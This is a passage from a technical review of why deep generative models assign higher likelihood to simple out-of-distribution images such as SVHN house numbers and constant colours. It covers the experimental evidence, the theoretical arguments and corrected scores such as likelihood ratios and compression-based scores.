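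The usual mask is a checkerboard, which leaves each hidden pixel surrounded by visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing could also predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. The scales were largest in flat areas, where a pixel surrounded by black is nearly always black.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the checkerboard with a mask that hides the top or bottom half of the image. The first layer now predicted the bottom half poorly from the top. The second layer, which predicts the top half from the bottom, reproduced the top of a digit almost perfectly, even though the flow had trained only on clothing. It could do this only because the first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, which the second layer then decoded.

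To block both shortcuts, they tried two changes:

- A "cycle mask" divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one. Information about a quadrant must then pass through several layers before the flow can use it to predict that same quadrant.
- A bottleneck squeezes the prediction network's signal through a small number of values (as few as 10 for Fashion-MNIST), too few to copy the visible pixels across.

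With either change, the flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, reversing the usual result. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell and that of clothing stayed the same. The flow trained on CelebA also improved, but still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Local prediction is evidently a large part of why flows give unfamiliar images high likelihoods, though blocking it did not remove the effect on colour images.

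Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained the flow on the 1,792 numbers it produced instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.06 to 0.73. The classifier had already learned about objects from labelled photographs, so the flow had not become better at recognising them by itself. But the result shows that a flow's likelihood can rank SVHN below CIFAR-10 when the input describes content rather than colours.

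Flows have the capacity to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN using pixels alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated them clearly. But it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one OOD dataset did not make the flow separate another.

Ordinary training does not favor such a solution. Given any bounded density, one can move probability from regions away from the training images into tiny regions around any other finite set of images. The new density fits the training data exactly as well as the old one but gives the chosen images arbitrarily high likelihood. Which of these equally good densities a model learns depends on its architecture and on how training searches for a solution.

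### The same ranking from different training data

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, tested how much of Glow's likelihood comes from local patterns. They ranked images by likelihood under different models and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

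They began with a very crude substitute for Glow. For each pixel, it computes the difference from the average of the surrounding 3 × 3 block, looks up how common that difference is, and adds up the logarithms of these frequencies over the image. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images had a correlation above 0.83 with Glow's. The correlation was above 0.95 for small Glow models limited to patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which are too small to hold most objects.

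They also made hybrid images using the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. The amplitudes record how much coarse and fine variation the picture has, and the phases record where the waves line up, which determines the shapes. A hybrid with the amplitudes of one image and the phases of another looks much more like the second. However, the hybrids' likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

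If local patterns determine the likelihood, and all photographs share them, the choice of training photographs should have little effect on it. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a general collection. Every pair of models ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96.

This explains the asymmetry that Nalisnick and colleagues found. Glow's AUROC was 0.983 with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, but 0.088 with the roles reversed. Both models rank the images in nearly the same order, with SVHN images as the most likely, and that order is correct when SVHN is the ID dataset. A high AUROC on a single pair of datasets can therefore depend very little on what the model learned about its own training set.

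Architecture matters more. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones, which have no built-in notion of neighbours. With Fashion-MNIST as ID and MNIST as OOD, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, even though the fully connected model was a much worse density model by the usual measure, averaging 4.8 BPD on Fashion-MNIST against 2.9 for the convolutional one.

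Convolutional Glow holds some information about image content, but this information contributes little to the total likelihood. The model sets aside part of its latent vector at each of three scales, from fine to coarse, so one can compute each scale's contribution separately. The coarsest scale alone gave an AUROC of 0.929 for SVHN, against 0.088 for the full likelihood. For CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case, it gave 0.600 against 0.517. So even the coarsest scale helps mostly when the two datasets look very different.

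Umapathi and colleagues found a similar division in PixelCNN++ by removing parts of the trained network. The innermost layers combine information from distant parts of the image. Removing just the innermost block left the likelihood of SVHN images almost unchanged but noticeably lowered that of CIFAR-10 images. They also turned images upside down. A PixelCNN++ trained on faces gave inverted faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, but it gave traffic signs practically the same likelihood either way up. The model had learned how a face is arranged, but this knowledge contributed little to the likelihood compared with local prediction.

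### Training on the least likely images

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tests the preference for simple images within a single dataset. It ranks the CIFAR-10 test images from most to least likely under each model and compares this ranking with one by JPEG file size, smallest first. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier correlations, which included constant images and noise at the extremes.

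The rank correlation with JPEG simplicity was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive model built like the GPT language models. Although the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10, its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with that of PixelCNN++. When simplicity was measured by the average difference between neighbouring pixels instead of file size, the correlation stayed at 0.73 for iGPT but fell to 0.55 for PixelCNN++ and 0.49 for the diffusion model.

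A model might assign high likelihood to simple images because its training set contained many of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues used trained models to find the least likely tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the busiest ones, and trained new models on those alone. They also trained models on a single image, the one to which Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++ all assigned the lowest likelihood. The next table gives the rank correlation of each new model with the corresponding model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Paired figures come from two different points in training.

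| Training data | Glow | iGPT | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely 10% of images | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 |
| Single least likely image | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A Glow model trained only on busy photographs ranked the test images just as the original did, with the simple ones given the highest density. Lu and colleagues conclude that how a model ranks images by density can be largely independent of how common similar images were in its training data. This holds for whole images but is less clear for small patches, because even a busy photograph has neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and a model can learn to predict one from the other without training on simple pictures.

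Training does not always produce a preference for simple images. PixelCNN++ is the exception when trained on a single image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted that image's colours and textures, because the test images it ranked highest superficially resembled the training image.

Tests on untrained networks show how much of the ranking comes from architecture rather than training. Untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ show no trace of the ranking found after training, but untrained Glow already has a correlation of 0.48 with it. Untrained Glow's correlations with Glow trained on one image are higher, at 0.70 and 0.75. Part of Glow's single-image result therefore comes from its architecture, so iGPT's 0.96 and 0.94 are better evidence that training on one image can be enough to produce the ranking.

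Lu and colleagues also tested I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that learn to represent images rather than generate them. Neither network outputs a likelihood, so the researchers estimated one from how much the network stretches the space around each image. I-JEPA's ranking by estimated likelihood correlated with JPEG simplicity at 0.58. DINOv2's ranking of CIFAR-10 images had almost no correlation with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (between −0.07 and −0.02).

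They attribute this to how much CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged for DINOv2, combined with some peculiarity of that network. DINOv2 agreed with the other models on full-size ImageNet photographs. Enlargement can't be the whole reason, since I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images and still produced the usual ranking.

### Tabular data

If local correlations between pixels are responsible, the effect should be weaker in data without pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used two tables of physics measurements, training a flow on one class of events and treating the other as OOD. The AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.88, all above chance.

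Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extended this to 47 tabular datasets. They trained a flow on half of the normal examples in each and used plain likelihood to detect the anomalies. The flow averaged an AUROC of 0.86, the highest of the 14 methods they compared, and ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets.

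Their claim that the failure is rare depends partly on how they define it. They count a failure only if a large enough share of the other methods beat the flow and the narrowest of those wins exceeds a set margin. A low AUROC alone isn't enough, because the dataset may just be hard. On a dataset called yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and 7 of the 13 other methods did better, but one of them won by only 0.0002, so yeast does not count. Most of the other methods also fell below 0.5 there, which supports excluding it. But under this rule, a single method that barely beats the flow can keep a dataset from counting as a failure, even if all the others clearly beat it. The flow's high average is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this definition.

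Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the effect is rarer in tables than in images. Most of their tables have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and columns in a table are usually less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. Because tables differ from images in both ways, the rarity of the effect doesn't by itself show which difference is responsible. Kirichenko and colleagues' flow on EfficientNet features ranked SVHN below CIFAR-10 even though it had 1,792 inputs, more than half the number of values in the image, which suggests that high dimension is not enough to cause the effect.

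### Possible causes

The evidence that models assign higher likelihood to simpler images is strong, because the pattern holds across several kinds of model and after large changes to the training data. Lu and colleagues leave the reason open. Coupling layers explain much of Glow's behavior, but PixelCNN++ and iGPT don't have them. Lu and colleagues found that the volume element almost completely determines Glow's ranking, with a correlation of 0.9975, but it isn't the root cause either, because Nalisnick and colleagues still found higher likelihoods for SVHN when the volume element was constant.

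Local prediction is the best candidate explanation, since it applies to both flows and autoregressive models and fits the results with patches, hybrid images and tables. It does not obviously explain why a single photograph is enough for iGPT but not for PixelCNN++, or why some flat colours get very low likelihoods even though every pixel equals its neighbours.

None of these experiments included an energy-based model. The 2019 EBM's AUROC of 0.30 on constant images suggests that it also assigns higher likelihood to simple images, though less strongly, but the experiments didn't test whether its energies follow file size within CIFAR-10, or would after training only on busy images. Because all the models only approximated the distribution they learned from, the experiments also can't show whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign a grey square a lower likelihood than a photograph.

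## Mathematical arguments about density as a detector

A likelihood detector can fail because the model has learned the wrong density for unfamiliar images, in which case a better model would help. It can also fail because low density is the wrong criterion, in which case even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would assign some OOD images higher density than photographs. Nobody has a perfect model to test, so several researchers have approached the question mathematically. Their conclusions conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about the true distribution of photographs.

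### Smaller variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues asked when a model trained on one distribution, p*, would assign a higher average log-likelihood to another distribution, q. They approximated the model's log-density near a point x₀ by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature there:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Averaging this expression over q, averaging it again over p*, and subtracting removes the constant term:

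E_q[log p] − E_p*[log p] ≈ gᵀ(E_q[x] − E_p*[x]) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices, which describe how far each distribution spreads around x₀ and in which directions. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both distributions have mean x₀, the first term is zero and only the difference in spread remains. When the log-density curves downwards around the mean, the less spread-out distribution has the higher average log-density because its points lie closer to the peak.

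For their constant-volume version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced H to one weight per colour channel, which gave

E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR-10[log p] ≈ (1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each channel, summed over the 1,024 pixels with values scaled to between 0 and 1. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN for almost any weights. That would explain why averaging five Glow models made no difference and why the gap lasted throughout training. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

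They described the approximation as crude. It is accurate only near x₀, and real photographs lie far from the average photograph. The means are also only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 levels on the 0–255 scale for some pixel values. The final formula covers only constant-volume flows, but the effect also appears in other kinds of model.

Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet it reversed the ranking, giving the SVHN images lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images.

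The noise variance of 0.0064 given in the paper does not fit the reported shift. Independent noise adds its variance to that of the pixels, so the total would have risen to about 0.0566. If 0.0064 was instead the standard deviation, the added variance would be 0.00004, which is exactly the reported change. The noise therefore probably had a standard deviation of about 1.6 levels on the 0–255 scale, too faint to notice. The objection to the variance explanation holds in both cases, since 0.0566 is also below CIFAR-10's variance.

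Such faint noise can matter this much because it is unpredictable. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 levels, drawn independently for each colour value, has an entropy of about 2.75 bits per value, and no model can encode the noisy images in fewer bits than that on average. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow averaged 2.389 BPD on clean SVHN images, so even an ideal model of noisy SVHN images would, on average, assign them a lower likelihood than Glow assigned the clean ones.

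Constant images provide a second counterexample. If each colour is random, every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. This exceeds CIFAR-10's variance, so a comparison of channel variances predicts that flat colours will be less likely than photographs. In the 2019 table, they are more likely under all three models.

These results rule out a comparison of single-pixel variances, but not the general formula with the full covariance matrices. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10. The log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the expansion is exact for this model. The Gaussian's likelihood got an AUROC of 0.02 with SVHN as OOD, as bad as any deep model's.

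In a Gaussian fitted to photographs, the log-density falls fastest in the directions in which photographs vary least, such as differences between neighbouring pixels. Smooth images vary little in those directions, so they get a high density. Independent noise adds equal variance in every direction, including these, so it can greatly lower the density while hardly changing the variance of any single pixel. This agrees with the experiments that traced the likelihood to local prediction. It also means a model can show the SVHN effect without being deep, convolutional or badly trained.

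### The typical set

The second argument concerns high-dimensional distributions in general. A standard Gaussian with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, 3,072, has the log-density

log p(x) = −‖x‖²/2 + constant

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. Each coordinate of a random sample has an average square of 1, so ‖x‖² is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample. The log-density at the centre is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). The density itself is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher.

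Yet samples almost never fall near the centre. Their distance from it averages about 55.4 and varies by only about 0.7 from sample to sample. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and the volume of a thin shell around the centre grows as the 3,071st power of its radius. The region near the centre has so little volume that it holds almost no probability, even though the density is highest there.

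In information theory, the typical set contains the sequences of independent draws whose average log-density is close to the distribution's expected log-density. For long sequences, this set holds nearly all the probability. Under the typical set hypothesis, which applies this idea to images, SVHN images may lie in a region where the true CIFAR-10 distribution has high density but very little probability, like the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. If so, even a perfect model would give SVHN images a high likelihood, and a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

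Wang and colleagues favour this line of explanation but point out that existing proofs that log-densities concentrate around their average cover only certain classes of distribution, such as those with independent components or a log-concave density. The distribution of natural images is not known to belong to any of these classes. The theorem about long sequences of independent draws does not directly apply, because an image is a single draw whose pixels depend heavily on one another.

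Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that typicality depends on which feature one measures. The centre of the Gaussian is extremely atypical if the feature is distance from the centre, but perfectly typical if it is the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies at exactly the typical distance, but its average is 55 standard deviations from 0. The formal definition removes this choice by using the log-density as the feature, though Li and colleagues reply that the log-density depends on how one represents the data.

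Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the hypothesis in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. House numbers can have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution only if they belong to its support, the set of images it could produce. They find this implausible, since one would not expect a house number to turn up in CIFAR-10 even after infinitely many draws. They also prove that if the supports of the two datasets overlap, no detector can separate them without error, and a less accurate model of CIFAR-10 may then detect house numbers better than a perfect one.

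The proof shows that some error is unavoidable, but it puts no lower limit on the size of that error. Points within a distance of 1 from the centre of the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian lie inside its support, yet a detector that flags all such points would almost never flag a sample from the Gaussian. Detection can therefore be perfect for practical purposes even when the supports overlap.

Another objection is that the typical set is not the only small set with high probability. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a long sequence of coin tosses with a 75% chance of heads. A typical sequence has about 75% heads, so the all-heads sequence is outside the typical set, even though it is the single most probable sequence. With 100 tosses, it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Swapping it for one of those sequences gives a set of the same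 size with slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability can't be the reason for excluding it. Anyone who excludes it must have a reason to expect such sequences from another source.

### How a good model can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to estimation error instead. They argue that house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so a perfect model would detect SVHN perfectly, but existing models wrongly assign them positive density. However, models trained on CIFAR-10 don't generate house numbers. If the error were large enough to give SVHN images higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, we might expect house numbers to appear in the samples.

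They answer with a small example. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a separate OOD set contains 10,000. The model moves 1% of the probability from the in-distribution images to the OOD set, spread evenly. Each in-distribution image then has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, while each OOD image has 0.01 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Every OOD image is therefore more probable than every in-distribution image, even though 99% of the model's samples are in-distribution.

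The log-likelihood on real images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, a difference too small to notice when evaluating a model. The drop is even smaller when the OOD set is smaller. With 100 OOD images, the model needs to move only 0.01% of the probability, and the log-likelihood falls to −13.8156.

Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent such mistakes, because it scores the model only on the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues had already trained a flow against a known OOD set. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, training it on Fashion-MNIST five times in the usual way and five times with an added penalty for giving MNIST digits a high likelihood. With the penalty, the AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of Fashion-MNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Like the flow, this model had seen the OOD set in training, so it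 is not a general detector.

The two sides agree that a region can have high density and negligible probability. They disagree about whether the OOD images lie in such regions of the true distribution or only of the model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test their assumption of separate supports, because it concerns images that would never appear in a finite sample.

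Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which the true density is known by training a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treating it as the true distribution. They then trained a PixelCNN++ and Du and Mordatch's EBM on 80,000 samples from the VAE. They made OOD images by setting half of the VAE's latent code to zero, which moves an image towards the dense centre of the latent Gaussian. These images had a higher density under the VAE than ordinary samples, so an accurate model should also assign them a higher density.

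Both models gave the OOD images higher likelihoods, but the EBM separated the two groups much less clearly than the true density did. Fewer OOD images ranked above the ordinary ones under the EBM, so its likelihood would have looked like a better detector because its density was less accurate. The experiment shows that ranking fewer OOD images above ordinary ones, as the EBM did in the 2019 table, is not by itself evidence of a better density model. It doesn't show that house numbers have a high true density, since Wang and colleagues chose their OOD images to have one.

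### Constant images and intrinsic dimension

In the example with a million images, the OOD set is small because it has few members. For continuous data, the equivalent is a set with few dimensions. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation on local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay within the data. A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although the sheet has two dimensions.

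Constant images are an especially clear case because they form a set with only 3 dimensions, one each for red, green and blue, in a space of 3,072. The set has no thickness in the other 3,069 directions, so a model can assign very high density to an extremely thin layer around it while giving that layer almost no probability.

Kamkari and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, placed far apart. The first stands for the in-distribution data and has nearly all the weight, 1 − δ. It has a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller one, ε, in the third, so it is shaped like a pancake. The second has the tiny weight δ and spreads by σ in only one direction, so it is shaped like a needle. The ratio of the densities at the two centres is

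p(needle) / p(pancake) ≈ δσ / ε

With σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the needle's centre is 1,000 times as dense as the pancake's, but only one sample in a million comes from the needle. Making the needle thinner raises its density further without changing its probability.

They define the "volume" that a model gives to a region as its probability divided by its density. In the example this volume is proportional to

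ε³ · (σ/ε)^LID

where LID is the local intrinsic dimension. Each missing dimension divides the volume by σ/ε. If photographs had only 30 dimensions and σ/ε were 100, constant images would have 27 fewer dimensions and a volume 10⁵⁴ times smaller. The true dimension of photographs is unknown, but it must be far more than 3.

Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow assigned the constant mid-grey image 0.589 BPD, or 1,809 bits for the whole image. If we treat the density as the probability of the stored image, and suppose that each of the 256³ (about 17 million) constant images had the same probability as the mid-grey one, their total probability would be less than 10⁻⁵³⁷. Nobody would ever see one among the model's samples, and removing them all would not measurably improve the likelihood of photographs. Training would therefore do practically nothing to correct the high densities of constant images,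 if they are an error.

The same reasoning explains why models give low density to uniform noise, which spreads over all 3,072 dimensions. Total probability cannot exceed one, so a model can give high density only to a limited volume. Glow averaged 3.464 BPD on photographs. Fewer than one noise image in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ could have a density as high as that average, whatever the network had learned. An AUROC of 1.0 on noise is therefore almost guaranteed mathematically for any model that gives photographs high density.

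Kamkari and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why the failure arises with simpler OOD data but not with more complex data. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume that the true distribution has a density of about zero on the OOD images. As a remedy, they propose accepting an image as in-distribution only if both its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high.

Their account shows how a model can assign high density to simple images, but low dimension does not force it to do so. The flat colours that Umapathi and colleagues tested all belong to the same 3-dimensional set, yet their likelihoods differed enormously. Kamkari and colleagues refer to the experiments on local prediction in flows to explain why models place density near simple images at all, and they suppose that other kinds of model behave similarly. The link between dimension and probability is also partly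 heuristic, since it assumes that photographs lie close to low-dimensional surfaces and relies on an approximation for very small neighbourhoods.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the model has learned the true density exactly, so there is no estimation error. They argue that even then, density alone does not determine which inputs are unusual, because density depends on how the data is represented.

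The reason is the change of variables that normalizing flows use. If an invertible function f turns each input x into z = f(x), the density of z is the density of x divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, so density rises where f pushes points together and falls where f pulls them apart. The transformation loses no information, since its inverse recovers x from z.

Changing how data are represented can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a density-based detector would treat 0.1 as the more unusual value. If the same data are written as z = x⁴, the density becomes 2x / (4x³) = 1 / (2x²), which is about 0.62 for the first point and 50 for the second, so the detector would now treat the first point as more unusual.

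With z = x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere and the detector cannot rank points. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar transformation exists in any number of dimensions if the density is positive on a convex region. It replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it, which makes the distribution uniform over a cube. Every point then has the same density, so a test for typical log-densities also fails because it accepts every point. Le Lan and Dinh also construct transformations that give each point almost any chosen density by changing a single coordinate.

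Ordinary image operations can also have a large effect. Scaling all the pixel values by the same factor preserves the ranking because it changes every density equally. Squaring them, which roughly converts stored pixel values into physical light intensities, changes the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, squaring multiplies the density by 1 / (2v) for each colour value v. A constant dark grey image with v = 0.25 gains 3,072 bits of log-likelihood, and a white one with v = 1 loses 3,072. The difference between their log-likelihoods therefore shifts by 6,144 bits, nearly twice the 3,300-bit gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

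Le Lan and Dinh turn this into the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether an input is judged out-of-distribution should not change when we re-encode it reversibly. They compare this with classification, where a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat in any file format. Density-based detectors violate the principle. People who use them in effect assume that the chosen coordinates are the right ones, usually without saying why.

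Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes a density that is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that no invertible transformation can bring a point of zero density into the support, so the argument loses its force for the CIFAR-10 test if the true density of house numbers is zero. The argument also applies only to densities. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to integer pixel values, and relabelling those values reversibly would not change any image's probability. Yet PixelCNN++ ranks SVHN and constant images above photographs, as Glow does, so the choice of coordinates can't be the whole cause of the failure.

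Some quantities, such as the ratio of two densities, do not change with the coordinates. If q is the density of the OOD data, the transformation divides p and q by the same factor, so q(x)/p(x) stays the same. In the example with z = x⁴, suppose the OOD data are uniform, so that q = 1. At x = 0.1 the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 before the change and 250/50 = 5 after it. However, computing the ratio requires a second distribution, q, in addition to p.

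### What the density is compared with

Li and colleagues argue that the ratio is what a detector should have been computing all along. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [q(x) / p(x)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, when out-of-distribution images come from a known density q, ranking images by q(x)/p(x) gives the highest possible AUROC, where p is the density of the training data. A model of the training data supplies only p(x), which does not determine this ratio. An image that is rare in CIFAR-10 may be even rarer in every other source, and a common one may be more common elsewhere.

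Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ID data from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from N(2,1). The detector uses the log-density of a model N(μ,1), so it ranks points by their distance from μ. They plot the AUROC against μ, and the exact values are easy to derive.

For the perfect model, μ = 0, the detector is right when the ID point X is closer to 0 than the OOD point Y is. That happens when Y² − X², which equals (Y − X)(Y + X), is positive. The two factors are independent, and each has mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign:

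AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

If we move μ far to the left, every point lies to the right of it, and the detector treats larger values as more OOD. It is right when Y > X, which happens with probability 0.921. This is the best possible result, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2) also increases with x. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other values of μ. We measure the fit to the ID data by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is μ²/2 here.

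| Model mean μ | Divergence from the true ID density (nats) | AUROC, OOD data from N(2,1) | AUROC, OOD data from N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Far to the left | Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A model that is wrong by one standard deviation already detects the OOD data almost as well as possible. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in images. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and partly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fit new samples worse than the true density did (3.67 BPD against 3.45), but it was better at detecting CelebA faces as OOD (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

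The last column of the table, which is not part of Li and colleagues' example, shows the drawback of the wrong models. If the OOD data lie on the other side, the exact density still gets 0.855, but the far-left model does much worse than chance, and its average over the two sides is 0.5. If OOD points come from both sides equally often, the exact density gives the best possible ranking, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) increases with the distance from 0. The example therefore shows that a better density model can be a worse detector for one particular alternative, but it gives no reason to prefer a worse model when the alternative is unknown.

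Ranking by density still makes an assumption about the alternative. It gives the same order as the ratio when q is constant, meaning the OOD inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. For images this is uniform noise, the only dataset on which all three models in the 2019 table were perfect. Whether inputs are "spread evenly" also depends on the coordinates, because noise that is uniform in pixel values is no longer uniform after we square them.

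Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score, even one computed from the exact ID density, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector's AUROC is 0.5, provided that different images can share the same score. Such a distribution can be built by making some images more common and others less common among those with equal scores, while keeping the overall distribution of scores the same. The detector then rejects the same share of ID and OOD images at every threshold.

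Their illustration uses a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. If we move every sample onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, the new data look nothing like the old, but their log-densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution. A test for typical log-densities also fails to detect the change, because it uses only the log-density.

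The proof covers likelihoods, energies and likelihood ratios, but it shows only that an undetectable distribution exists for each score, not that one will occur in practice. House numbers are detectable, since a reversed likelihood separates them well from CIFAR-10. CelebA comes closer to being undetectable, since log-likelihood did no better than chance on it in one recent study, although a person can easily tell a face from a truck. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors means little until researchers specify which OOD distributions matter.

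## Trials of corrected likelihood scores

Several researchers have kept the trained model and changed the score they compute from it. Most of these corrections date from 2018 to 2020, and papers from 2026 retest some of them and propose others. Nearly all the tests on images use SVHN. None of the results below covers Textures, and only one paper gives AUROCs for constant images. The models are trained on CIFAR-10 unless another dataset is named, and a higher score again means more in-distribution.

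### Likelihood ratios

A density ratio needs a second distribution. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, obtained one by training a second model, p_b, on randomly corrupted copies of the training images:

s(x) = log p(x) − log p_b(x)

The likelihood-ratio correction is based on the idea that background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a handwritten digit, make likelihoods misleading. It uses two models, one trained on the original images and the other on copies with some pixels randomly corrupted. The corruption damages the shapes in an image but leaves much of the background intact, so both models should find the background about equally probable. Subtracting the second model's log-likelihood from the first's should then leave what is specific to the training images. As *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection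 with likelihood-based generative models* points out, this works only if the two models capture the background equally well.

Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.912 on SVHN for their likelihood ratio. Kim and Yoon retested the ratio in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), using a residual flow, a type of normalizing flow, and corrupting each pixel with a probability of 0.2. Compared with plain likelihood, the ratio raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.026 to 0.851. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.087 for a model trained on MNIST digits and tested on Fashion-MNIST clothing, and from 0.582 to 0.183 for a model trained on CelebA faces and tested on CIFAR-10.

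A different corruption rate might have avoided these failures. The method has two settings, the corruption rate and the strength of a penalty on the background model's weights, and the training images alone do not show which values will work best for OOD detection.

### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor, which needs no training:

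s(x) = L(x) − BPD(x)

L(x) measures an image's complexity as its compressed file size in bits per colour value. A lossless compressor implies a probability distribution in which an image that compresses to b bits has probability 2⁻ᵇ. The score is therefore also a log-likelihood ratio between the trained model and the compressor, which acts as a general model of all images. It is positive when the trained model encodes the image in fewer bits than the compressor, so zero is a natural threshold, although the AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

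The table gives the AUROCs before and after the correction, using a compressor called FLIF.

| OOD dataset | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
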